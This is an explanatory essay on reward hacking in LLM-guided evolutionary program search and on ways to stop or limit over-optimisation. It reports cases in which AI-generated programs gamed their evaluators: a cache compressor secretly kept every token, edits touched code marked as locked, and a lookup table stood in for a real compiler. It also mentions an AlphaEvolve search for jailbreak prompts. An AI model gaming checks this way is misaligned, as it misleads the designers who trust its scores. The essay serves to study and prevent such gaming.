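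Reward hacking could still occur if programs were sampled independently instead of evolved over generations, because somebody would still have to pick the program with the highest score. But programs would no longer inherit exploits from earlier ones. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. Suppose one in 1,000 independent programs contains an exploit. A designer with 8,000 programs would have to discard about eight and could then choose from the rest. In an evolutionary run, the first program with an exploit could become the ancestor of much of the later population.

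For tasks like the last four in the table, independent sampling seems a sensible first choice. It performs almost as well as evolving solutions over generations, and exploits can't spread through the pool by inheritance. Using generations is easier to justify when a good solution needs a long series of improvements.

### Do more capable models hack more often?

SpecBench suggests that stronger models hack less. Zhao and colleagues measured the average gap between each model's pass rates on visible and hidden tests, and compared it with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but those with higher MMLU scores passed more of the hidden ones. Even the strongest models had some gap.

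But the gap also includes failures caused by lack of skill. In a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each command, and the commands failed when a test combined them. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate hacking, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Weaker models made this kind of mistake more often, so the trend may mostly show that stronger models are better programmers.

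Incomplete tests can also cause a gap between visible and hidden test scores. Claude's C Compiler, which a language model wrote under continuous human supervision, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that passes three numbers to a function expecting two. Its developers had relied on a test suite that contained only valid programs.

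Other evidence suggests that hacking increases. Bäuerle and colleagues consider AlphaEvolve's hacks particularly ingenious because a language model writes the edits. The lookup-table compiler also took considerable programming skill. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which further training with reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Developers often use such training to make models more capable, but this result compares training methods, so greater capability may not have caused the increase.

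An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench found no consistent ranking of three leading models by how often they hacked. It counted a result as hacking when the score used in the search improved but performance on a more realistic private test did not. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hacking rate of the three on speeding up code for graphics processors (84%, against 71% for GPT-5.1-Codex) but the lowest on a set of ten algorithm-design problems (33%, against 56%). With so few problems, though, the results on that second set varied widely between runs.

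A more capable model can more easily write both the honest solution and the exploit, and selection keeps whichever scores higher. The lookup table replaced the real compiler because it passed 97% of the visible tests and the real one passed 53%. If Codex had written a real compiler that passed 98%, AIDE would not have chosen the table over it. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, however, cheating earns more reward than even perfect honest play, so a more capable model would not remove the advantage of cheating.

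## What happens if the search runs on after the task is solved?

Suppose a search has found an honest program that does its task well, and the designer leaves it running in the hope of a slightly better one. Every new candidate has a small chance of being an exploit that outscores all the honest programs. If that chance is p and each candidate is an independent draw, the chance of meeting at least one such exploit among N candidates is

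1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each candidate independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an exploit, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that the search has found at least one is then about 22% after 500 candidates, 53% after 1,500 and 92% after 5,000. Once an exploit appears, selection that always keeps the top scorer will keep it, because no program that solves the task as intended can score higher.

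Suppose also that the best honest program improves from 90 to 91 points between the 500th candidate and the 5,000th, and that an exploit is worth nothing. A designer who takes the top scorer can expect a real value of about 0.78 × 90 = 70 after 500 candidates, but only about 0.08 × 91 = 7 after 5,000. This is an extreme case of over-optimisation, where further gains on the proxy bring no gain, or a loss, on the intended task.

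In a real search, p isn't constant. Mutation changes existing candidates, so an exploit becomes more likely once most of its parts are in the population. An exploit can also spread once it appears, as tampering did in the gridworld runs. If the evaluator has no flaw worth exploiting, p is zero.

### A compressor that stopped compressing

This happened in a project on saving memory in language models. When a model reads a long prompt, it stores some numbers for every token and reuses them as it writes its answer. This store, the key-value cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for programs that decide which tokens to drop from the cache.

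Each candidate program scored every token for importance and returned the positions of the tokens to keep. In the longest run, each program was supposed to discard 83% of the tokens. The evaluator then measured how accurately the language model did a set of long-prompt tasks with the remaining tokens, such as finding an item hidden in a long text. It used a small sample of the tasks first, then a larger one.

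At iteration 1073, the best program was legitimate and scored 90.51 on the first stage and 90.70 on the second. The project's best method scored about 91. By iteration 1264, the best program kept every token, though it appeared to discard 83% of them. It scored 96.06 and 95.61, about the same as a model with its whole cache, which scores about 95.7.

The exploit came from deleting five characters. The honest version of the code ended with this line, where k is the number of tokens to keep:

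`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

The function `argpartition` lists all the token positions with the k highest-scoring ones at the end, and the slice `[-k:]` keeps only those k. For a 1,000-token prompt and a k of 170, the line returns 170 positions. Without the slice, it returns all 1,000, and the evaluator didn't count the positions returned.

The score measured accuracy but did not check whether a program had compressed the cache. Discarding tokens normally loses information, so a program that compressed the cache had almost no chance of outscoring one that kept everything. OpenEvolve replaces a stored program only with one that scores strictly higher. The exploit scored higher, and the search did not retain the program from iteration 1073 that did compress the cache.

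The exploit came from a different line of descent and changed code that the researchers had marked as locked, because OpenEvolve did not enforce the marking. Poudel and colleagues therefore argue that the genuine design was displaced by a mutation outside the editable code, not by selection against that kind of design. Selection still made the exploit the winner, however. Taking the top scorer at the end would have yielded a compressor that saved no memory. The researchers instead reported the program from iteration 1073 as the result of the run.

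This evidence comes from a single run. The researchers started three runs of 1,500 iterations, but two stalled before saving anything, and each run could take a week. An earlier run with the same kind of starting program lasted 500 iterations and ended with an honest program that scored 89.71 on the second stage. The longer run had beaten that score by about one point by iteration 1073, but within the next 191 iterations its leading program was no longer honest. With only one run of each length, even the one-point gain could be due to chance.

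Short runs weren't safe either. The researchers ran four searches of 500 iterations each from a simpler starting program, and two produced winners that scored 95.6 on the full set of tasks while supposedly discarding 88% of the tokens. That was suspiciously close to the score for the whole cache, so the researchers checked which tokens the winners kept and found the same missing slice. After they restored it, one winner fell to 68.2 and the other to 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the project's best method.

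The exploit had made a mediocre program and a very poor one look equally good. Once a program keeps every token, its importance scores have no effect on the result, so selection can no longer improve or even preserve them.

If half of all 500-iteration runs found this exploit, the chance per iteration would be about 1 in 720, and about 88% of 1,500-iteration runs would find it. Four runs are far too few to establish this rate. The true rate may be lower, because other 500-iteration runs in the project ended with programs that used no exploit.

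The run that produced the project's best method lasted 25 iterations. The researchers had built its starting design using published methods and the failures of earlier runs. That design already scored about 91.2, and the run added about 0.2 points. With so little left to gain, a long search would mostly have added risk.

### Early and late programs from the same search

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case. The researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks using probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. Existing probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard design called an attention probe, and it tried about 2,500 variations in one large run.

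Two programs were kept, one from early in the run and one from the very end. The early program is simple. It takes the strongest response of each of its several detectors anywhere in the prompt and adds these up with learned weights. The final program has extra gates and penalties, and it also uses the weakest responses.

| Probe | Weighted error on the project's tests | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed when disguised by known jailbreaks | Median AUROC on other datasets |
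| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 0.9834 |
| Early program | 2.87% | 7.79% | 42.28% | 0.9830 |
| Final program | 2.53% | 4.76% | 11.28% | 0.9833 |

(A jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.)

Continuing the search improved results on the project's own tests. The early program achieved about two thirds of the total improvement and the rest of the run added the remainder, although these error rates are very uncertain. AlphaEvolve had also scored candidates partly on long prompts, which the researchers otherwise kept for testing, so the long-prompt results may overstate how well both programs perform.

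The last column shows results for a different language model on unrelated classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic. The three probes are practically equal there, so the later, more complicated design neither gained nor lost general ability. These datasets are a limited test, because they don't involve the shift from short prompts to long ones that the search had learned to handle.

Late in the run, the best programs began to contain strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues think the likely cause was one of their prompts, which asked the model for a "crazy" idea that nobody else would think of, rather than the length of the run.

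Their clearest case of reward hacking came from early runs on another task, in which AlphaEvolve searched for prompts that got past the safeguards. Some of the prompts were so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the missing response as a success. The researchers changed the evaluator to count a missing response as a failure. As in the 500-iteration compression runs, the search quickly found an exploit that was easy to reach.

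Noise was also a problem in the probe search. A probe's error depends partly on the random numbers that training starts from, so the lowest of many measured errors is partly due to luck. Kramár and colleagues believe that luck explains much of a large early drop in measured error. They reduced the problem by training each design several times, but the winning programs still improved less on the final tests than they had during the search.

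### Noise that disappoints and errors that take over

Noise of this kind tends to make the winner worse than its score indicates, but it doesn't necessarily make further selection harmful. A candidate's score is U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the error. If V and X are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better than average. The designer gets only half the apparent gain, but a candidate that scores 6 points above average is still better on average than one that scores 4 above.

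The result is very different if the error is usually small but occasionally enormous. In the invented example below, true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The designer sets a minimum score and picks at random from the candidates that reach it. In the middle column, the error follows the same bell curve as quality. In the right column, 999 candidates in 1,000 have no error, and the remaining one scores 100 points too high.

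| Minimum score | Average true quality, ordinary noise | Average true quality, rare huge errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The score in the right-hand column is exactly correct for 99.9% of candidates, and with a minimum score of up to 3, it selects better candidates than the noisy score does. But correctly scored candidates above 4 are much rarer than the 1 in 1,000 that are scored wrongly. With a minimum of 4, nearly all the candidates that qualify do so because of the error, and their true quality is only average.

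*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both columns, assuming that the error is independent of true quality. If very large errors are rare enough (light-tailed) and true quality has no upper limit, raising the minimum score raises the average true quality of the selected candidates without limit. If very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality (heavy-tailed), that average eventually returns to the average of all candidates, the same as a random pick would give on average.

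The result can be worse than a random pick only if the error is related to the quality. If the office robot could make heaps only in time it would otherwise spend cleaning, the robots with the most error in their scores would also be the worst cleaners, and selecting the highest scores would select for bad cleaning. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) work out a mathematical case of this type, in which the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest, so maximizing the proxy minimizes the true goal.

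In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is merely useless and strong when it does harm. They prove that, in the settings they study, the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. When the errors are related, the result also depends on which candidates have the large errors.

These theorems describe what happens as selection becomes extremely strong, but real scores usually have a maximum. The compression exploit beat the honest program by only about five points out of 100, which is not an enormous error. It won because exploits could score above 91 points and no one had found an honest program that did.

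### When the score leaves something out

A proxy can also be perfectly accurate about what it measures but omit something else that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about this, using a model in which people care about several things that compete for limited resources but the proxy includes only some of them. Maier, Maier and David (2025) summarise the result in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, writing that optimisation will reduce what the proxy omits by an arbitrarily large amount to increase what it includes by an arbitrarily small amount.

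An invented example shows how this can happen after a good start. A robot has ten hours a night to divide between cleaning (a hours) and checking that it doesn't damage anything (b hours). The real value of its work is ln a + ln b, but the proxy measures only a.

At first, the robot cleans for one hour, checks for one hour and stands idle for eight, for a value of 0. The search increases the cleaning to nine hours, using up the idle time, and the value rises to 2.2. Up to this point, the proxy and the value have risen together. After that, the robot can only clean for longer by checking less. At 9.9 hours of cleaning, the value is back to about 0. Going from 9.9 to 9.99 hours raises the proxy by less than 1%, but the value falls to −2.3. If the search can keep dividing the remaining time, the value has no lower limit.

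The early gains came from unused resources, and a designer who stopped the search when those ran out would have done well. The unlimited loss is less realistic, because it comes from a formula in which the value falls towards minus infinity as checking approaches zero, while a robot can do only limited damage to an office. A real search may also stall long before it reaches that extreme.

In the cache programs, accuracy, which counted toward the score, similarly conflicted with saving memory, which did not. But a single edit took the program from heavy compression to none, so a designer watching for a gradual decline would have had no warning.

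### A rise and fall in language models

The best-known experiments on over-optimisation involve language models trained by reinforcement learning. Developers collect human judgements of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the first model to give answers with a high predicted reward, which is a proxy for how people would judge those answers.

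In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues studied the effects of continuing this training. According to Kwa and colleagues, when the trained model moved too far from the original model, its true performance began to fall. Gao and colleagues named this "overoptimization".

Kwa and colleagues later tried to explain when the fall should occur. They examined the scores that two openly available reward models gave to tens of thousands of pieces of text. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. If the errors were also independent of true quality, their theorems would imply that strong optimisation keeps improving true quality. They think the errors probably aren't independent in practice, so a fall like the one Gao and colleagues saw could happen even without heavy tails. They also warn that future reward models could have heavier tails.

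It's uncertain how closely evolutionary search follows these curves. Reinforcement learning usually changes one model in small steps, so the model's true performance can decline gradually. An evolutionary search can replace its best candidate with an unrelated one in a single iteration, as the compression run did.

### When is it harmless to run on?

Running on is harmless when the evaluator checks exactly what the designer wants, as in the classroom exercise of squaring numbers between 0 and 31. Once the search has found 31, more generations waste some computing time, and nothing else goes wrong as long as the program keeps a copy of its best candidate. (The basic genetic algorithm doesn't, so a mutation can destroy the best string even when the score is perfect.)

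The same applies to mathematical constructions that a computer can verify without rounding. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres that touch a central one. If it had kept running and found an arrangement of 594 that passed an exact check, that would have been another discovery.

The check has to cover everything the designer cares about. Poudel and colleagues closed the gap in their check by rejecting any program that returned the wrong number of tokens. This removed the advantage of keeping everything, but a designer who also cared about speed would need to test for speed too.

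An inexact evaluator can also be safe enough if its errors are only ordinary noise, unrelated to quality. Continuing the search is also safe if a genuine solution already has the highest possible score and the search replaces its best candidate only with one that scores strictly higher. But if an exploit reaches the maximum score first, the same rule prevents any genuine solution from replacing it.

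### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate the gap between proxy and goal for general-purpose AI. The theorems depend on how that gap behaves at the extremes, and calculating it would require a formula for the true goal, which nobody can write for something as complex as human preferences. They add that a proxy for such a goal leaves many things unconstrained, and that the gap can grow along any of them. They therefore consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise these systems, for example by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.

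Maier and colleagues' conclusion that the harmful case is the default goes further than the mathematics supports. The proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions, as they acknowledge, and not knowing the shape of an error doesn't show that it has the worst shape. The more modest claim, that a designer can't calculate the breaking point beforehand, is convincing, and it applies to smaller projects too. Poudel and colleagues could not have predicted that one of their runs would fail between iterations 1073 and 1264 while others would fail within 500.

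But a designer who can't predict the breaking point may still be able to detect it. Poudel and colleagues detected it without a complete formula for good compression.

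## How can a designer tell when to stop?

A designer who can't calculate the breaking point can still set a stopping rule, a condition chosen in advance that ends the search. The most common rules use only the scores or the population, so they can detect that progress has stalled but not that the search has moved away from the intended goal. Detecting that shift requires a held-out check, which becomes less reliable the more the designer uses it.

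### What the usual rules detect

*Termination Criteria in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ghoreishi, Clausen and Joergensen, 2017) sorts stopping rules into seven classes, from simple time limits to statistical tests of recent progress. None of the rules it describes uses a held-out check. The first four rules in the table are standard ones from this survey. The last rule, called early stopping, is common in machine learning.

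| Rule | What it detects | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop when a fixed budget of time, generations or evaluations runs out | Only the cost so far | Whether the search has finished or gone wrong |
| Stop when the best score reaches a target | A high enough proxy score | Whether an exploit produced the score |
| Stop after k generations without improvement | A plateau in the proxy score | Gains that come after the plateau |
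| Stop when the candidates or their scores become nearly alike | A population that has settled on one kind of solution | Better solutions of other kinds |
| Stop when the held-out score falls | A loss on the intended task | Anything the held-out check doesn't measure |

Two of these rules may never end a search, because a population can get stuck below the target score and a few odd candidates can keep the scores varied indefinitely. Ghoreishi and colleagues therefore recommend combining such rules with one that is certain to end the search, such as a time limit. Most rules also contain a number, such as k, that the designer has to find by trial and error. No finite k is completely safe, because a search can always produce k equal scores in a row before it finds the best solution.

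### Three rules applied to one run

Imagine the designer of the office robot looks at the best candidate every ten generations. The simulator produces the proxy score. For the held-out check, a person inspects a real office after the robot has cleaned it, and selection never uses the result. Both scores are out of 100, and the numbers are invented.

| Generation | Proxy score | Held-out score |
| --- | --- | --- |
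| 10 | 50 | 48 |
| 20 | 66 | 62 |
| 30 | 70 | 66 |
| 40 | 70 | 66 |
| 50 | 70 | 66 |
| 60 | 84 | 79 |
| 70 | 86 | 78 |
| 80 | 97 | 35 |
| 90 | 97 | 35 |
| 100 | 97 | 35 |
| 110 | 97 | 35 |

The robot has started emptying its bin onto the floor by generation 80. The next table shows when each rule would stop the learning process. The "no improvement" rule appears twice, with different waiting periods.

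| Rule | Stops at generation | Uses the robot from generation | Held-out score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy score reaches 95 | 80 | 80 | 35 |
| No improvement in the proxy at two checks in a row | 50 | 30 | 66 |
| No improvement in the proxy at three checks in a row | 110 | 80 | 35 |
| Held-out score falls at two checks in a row | 80 | 60 | 79 |

The exploit satisfies the target rule immediately. Under the patient version of the "no improvement" rule, it first counts as progress and then as a finished search. The impatient version avoids the exploit only because it stops before the robot becomes really good. Adjusting the patience can't solve this, because nothing in the proxy column distinguishes the real improvement at generation 60 from the exploit at generation 80. A diversity rule would have the same problem, since copies of the exploit would make the population more alike.

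A proxy score can also rise while the held-out score falls, even without any cheating. In *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026), a language model evolved programs for a document search system. Testing a program on the full-sized retrieval model took five hours, so the search used a much smaller model as a proxy. When the search could change what the small model learned to optimise, the proxy score rose from 52.1% to 53.8%, while the score on the full-sized model fell by 1.36 points. Full tests at all 100 steps would have taken about 500 hours, but testing only the leading program at every tenth step would take about 50 hours.

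*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared similar rules in a simulation of a computing platform that trains language models. In most of the simulated runs, a model learned to score highly with a reward model. In 60% of these, the model's true quality peaked a little after halfway through the run and then declined because of reward hacking.

| Rule | Hacking runs stopped | Other runs stopped by mistake |
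| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at a fixed point in the run | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop when the held-out score falls at two checks in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The training loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce, levelled off at about the same point in healthy and hacking runs, so it was a poor way to tell them apart. The excellent result for the held-out rule is less informative than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the quality curves themselves and gave every hacking run a decline for the rule to find. A real held-out check might not detect the damage.

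### Overfitting in genetic programming

Genetic programming evolves formulas or programs, often to fit data. A formula overfits when it matches accidental details of the data used to score it, so its error on those data falls while its error on new data rises. According to *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, researchers in the field's early years reported results on the same data they had used to compute fitness, which can't reveal overfitting.

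The usual remedy is to set aside some validation data and stop when the error on them rises. But this error often rises for a while and then falls again, so stopping at the first rise can be too hasty. A rule that Lutz Prechelt developed for neural networks allows for this by comparing two quantities:

loss = 100 × (current validation error ÷ lowest validation error so far − 1)

progress = 1000 × (average training error over the last few generations ÷ lowest training error in those generations − 1)

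The search stops when loss ÷ progress exceeds a threshold α. Suppose the validation error has risen from 0.20 to 0.22, an increase of 10%, so the loss is 10. If the recent training error averages 0.105 and its lowest value is 0.100, the average is 50 parts per thousand above the lowest value, so progress is 50. The ratio is then 0.2, and the search continues because the validation error may still recover. If the average is instead 0.1001, progress is 1 and the ratio is 10. The search would then stop if α were 7 but continue if α were 29.

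Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) tested this rule in *Where Should We Stop?*, comparing it with full runs of 150 generations on 15 problems. They measured the final error on a third set of data, used for neither selection nor stopping. Early stopping gave significantly worse formulas on four problems with α at 7, on one with α at 29, and on none with α at 51. With α at 51, the setting that stops latest, it also gave significantly better formulas on two problems and typically took about two thirds as long as a full run.

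On the other 13 problems, running for all 150 generations did no detectable harm, so early stopping mainly saved time. The comparison also makes the rule look somewhat better than it is, because Nguyen and colleagues tried five rules but reported only the best, and they chose the values of α that worked well on these problems.

In *Early Stopping Criteria to Counteract Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, Tuite, Agapitos and colleagues (2011) let 30 runs on each of two problems finish, then worked out where 13 versions of Prechelt's rules would have stopped them. The version that stopped soonest did so once the validation error was 2% above its lowest value so far. It caught the run's lowest validation error in 16 of the 30 runs on one problem and 8 of the 30 on the other. Versions that waited for three or more successive rises caught it in all 30 runs on both problems. The two groups of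 researchers prefer different rules, but in both experiments the settings that stopped soonest did worse.

### Why a held-out check wears out

The same experiment shows that the generation with the lowest validation error may not do best on other data. Tuite and colleagues also measured error on test data that played no part in stopping. On the harder problem, the patient rules picked the generation with the lowest validation error in all 30 runs, but that generation had the lowest test error in only 17, compared with 28 on the other problem. These counts don't show how much worse the chosen formulas were in the remaining runs, and some may have been nearly as good as the best.

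Picking the generation with the lowest validation error is itself a form of selection, and it favours luck as well as quality. Suppose a search produces 100 equally good candidates, each of which would pass 70% of all possible tests, and the designer checks each one on 100 tests drawn at random. A candidate will score about 70 on average, but if the scores are independent, the best of ten will score about 77 and the best of 100 about 81. A designer who reports 81 overstates the chosen candidate's true pass rate by about 11 percentage points, and this error grows with the number of candidates.

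More tests reduce the effect of luck, but they don't fix flaws in the check. If the office inspector never looks under the rug, choosing among many robots by inspection score will favour robots that hide dirt there. The held-out check then becomes a second fitness function and needs its own held-out check. For this reason, El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law.

*A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) recommends three sets of data: one for computing fitness, one for choosing among the evolved models, and one for estimating how well the chosen model will do on new data. That estimate stays trustworthy only if the designer doesn't choose a different model after seeing it.

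Deciding how often to check is hard. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, checking after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%, because the rule detected the decline too late. But more checks also give the designer more scores that are high by chance to choose from.

Testing programs on fresh data doesn't help if the same faulty evaluator scores them. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), every evaluation of the transaction-scheduling task used a new random workload, and the researchers re-evaluated the winning programs so that their scores wouldn't depend on one lucky draw. Neither step closed the loophole for incomplete schedules. A held-out check is most useful when it measures the task differently from the fitness function, as the office inspection does.

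### Betting that progress is over

*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) proposes a more sensitive way to detect a stall in systems where a language model repeatedly edits a prompt or a set of written instructions. Each round compares the edited version with the current one on the same tasks. For each task, let X be +1 if only the edited version succeeds, −1 if only the current one does, and 0 if they do equally well. The designer chooses ε, the smallest average gain that would justify another round.

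The rule resembles a gambler who bets that further rounds won't be worthwhile. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, and each task multiplies it by

1 + λ(ε − X)

where λ is the size of the bet. If edits still bring worthwhile gains, the stake isn't expected to grow. The search stops when the stake reaches 1/δ, where a smaller δ demands more evidence. Yin and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.05, so the stake had to reach 20.

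With 200 tasks and a λ of 0.2, an edit that fixes four tasks and breaks ten multiplies the stake by 1.002¹⁸⁶ × 1.202¹⁰ × 0.802⁴, or about 3.8. Three such rounds in a row would end the search. If the edits changed no results, the stake would grow by a factor of about 1.5 per round, and the search would end after eight rounds.

A new gambler starts in every round, so losses during the successful early rounds don't delay the alarm. When any gambler's wealth reaches 20, the round in which the richest gambler started is the estimate of when progress ended. The system then returns the version from just before that round.

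On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, the rule stopped the run after 4 of 40 planned rounds and returned the version from round 1. That version answered 82.43% of new questions correctly, compared with 82.00% for the full run, and the shorter run used 91.6% fewer tokens. On another benchmark, the rule stopped the run before a late edit that hacked the reward.

The second result depended on timing, because an exploit that turns failures into passes produces values of +1, which shrink the gambler's stake and keep the search going. The rule can therefore stop before an exploit appears, but it can't detect one. It also gives only modest protection against stopping too soon. While worthwhile gains continue, a δ of 0.05 guarantees an average of at least 20 rounds before a false alarm, which is only half of a 40-round run.

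### A rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall, as long as the designer knows roughly how inaccurate the proxy reward is. They derived it for reinforcement learning, not for evolutionary search.

The method represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, like a cut gem.

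Training on the proxy starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction. After one of these turns, the true reward may begin to fall even though the proxy is still rising.

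Let φ be the angle between the path and the proxy's direction, and θ the largest angle that the designer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward. In the worst case, the true reward points away on the other side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the path. The true reward is certain to rise only while φ + θ is less than 90°, which is the same as saying that cos φ is greater than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

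gain in proxy reward ÷ (distance moved × length of the proxy's vector) < sin θ

The left side equals cos φ, and the designer can compute it without knowing the true reward. Both the angle and the length leave out any part of the reward that changing the policy can't affect. If θ is 30°, sin θ is 0.5 and training can continue until the path has turned 60° from the proxy, but if θ is 60°, training has to stop at 30°.

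Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as the reward might fall under any reward function within the angle θ, although it would still rise under most of the others. About four fifths of the experiments had no fall to prevent, so much of this loss was probably unnecessary. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

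The guarantee depends on the designer's choice of θ. A designer with a slow but accurate way to measure the true reward, such as expert judgement, can use it to estimate the angle. But if the real angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no rule. A likely reason for setting θ too low is an exploit that nobody has thought of. For example, a designer who believed the mess count was nearly perfect would choose a small θ and let training continue into the heap-making.

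In principle, the rule doesn't require the smooth path of reinforcement learning. On an irregular path it may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents a fall. To use it in an evolutionary search, a designer would have to compute how often each controller takes each action in each situation, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment. It also isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a circuit or a sorting program. There seems to be no published test of the rule on evolutionary search, or any later test in larger environments.

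### The cost of stopping too early

Stopping early can also lead a designer to the wrong conclusion. In *Evolution isn't over until you click stop*, Olson describes simulations of prey evolving under attack from predators. He wanted to know which kinds of attack would make the prey swarm. After 1,200 generations, his usual limit, prey that faced random attacks showed no significant change. He was ready to conclude that random attacks don't favour swarming.

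A colleague asked Olson whether he had run the simulations for long enough. Olson added 800 generations, mostly to satisfy his colleague, and found a small but statistically significant increase where the results had seemed to level off. Random attacks did favour swarming, but so weakly that it became visible only after about 20,000 generations, roughly 20 times as long as under the other two kinds of attack.

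*A field guide to genetic programming* gives nearly the opposite advice. It says researchers typically limit runs to between 10 and 50 generations, because the early generations are usually the most productive and a solution that hasn't appeared by then is unlikely to appear in a reasonable time. Such a limit may be sensible for many fitting problems, especially when a designer can use the saved time for a new run from different starting candidates. But a limit of 50 generations would have ended Thompson's search about 4,000 generations before his circuit could switch cleanly between the two tones.

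Yin and colleagues also warn that an apparent plateau may come before further gains. Their rule handles this better than counting unchanged scores, because it also uses the results of rejected edits. Rejected edits that fix many tasks but break slightly more suggest that the search is still finding useful changes, even though the best score hasn't moved. Still, the rule assumes that worthwhile progress doesn't resume once it ends, so it might well have wrongly signaled a stop for Olson's prey.

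A designer who saves the whole population can stop a simulation, run a held-out check, and resume the search from the same point. The designer can then let a promising run continue through a long plateau, while keeping each earlier winner in case a later one turns out to be an exploit.

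## What can limit the search besides stopping it?

A stopping rule limits how long a search runs. A designer can also limit how strongly the search selects in each round, penalize candidates for the damage they do, or restrict what they can change. These limits apply before anyone notices a problem, which helps when nobody can predict at what point the search will go wrong.

### Accepting a good enough candidate

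Satisficing means accepting any candidate that scores above a threshold instead of looking for the highest score. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman suggests adapting satisficing for evolutionary search because side effects may often come from extreme optimisation.

The threshold doesn't determine which acceptable candidate the designer will get. In the office example, a threshold of seven messes admits 1010 and 1110, which clean properly, but also 1111, which makes heaps. A search that stops at the first acceptable candidate returns whichever one is easiest to reach. Here that candidate cleans properly, but in the tomato-watering gridworld, where cheating took only a short walk, it would almost certainly cheat.

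Satisficing has another weakness when the candidate is a capable AI agent. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that an agent told to do well enough might build a maximiser to do the job, since maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold.

### Picking at random from the top

The post introduces a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, that does specify how to choose. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution that the designer trusts, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

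Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out why this limits harm. A quantilizer squeezes all the probability into a fraction q of the base distribution, so no candidate becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

Imagine 10,000 equally likely candidates, five of which are exploits that outscore all the others.

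| Method | Number of candidates it picks from | Chance of picking an exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pick | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 100 | 5% |
| Maximiser | The top scorers only | 100% |

The exploits are all at the top, which is the worst case, so both quantilizers reach the limit exactly. The drawback is a weaker honest candidate. If honest quality follows a bell curve and the score measures it correctly, an honest pick averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean when q is 10% and 2.7 when q is 1%, compared with nearly 3.9 for the best honest candidate.

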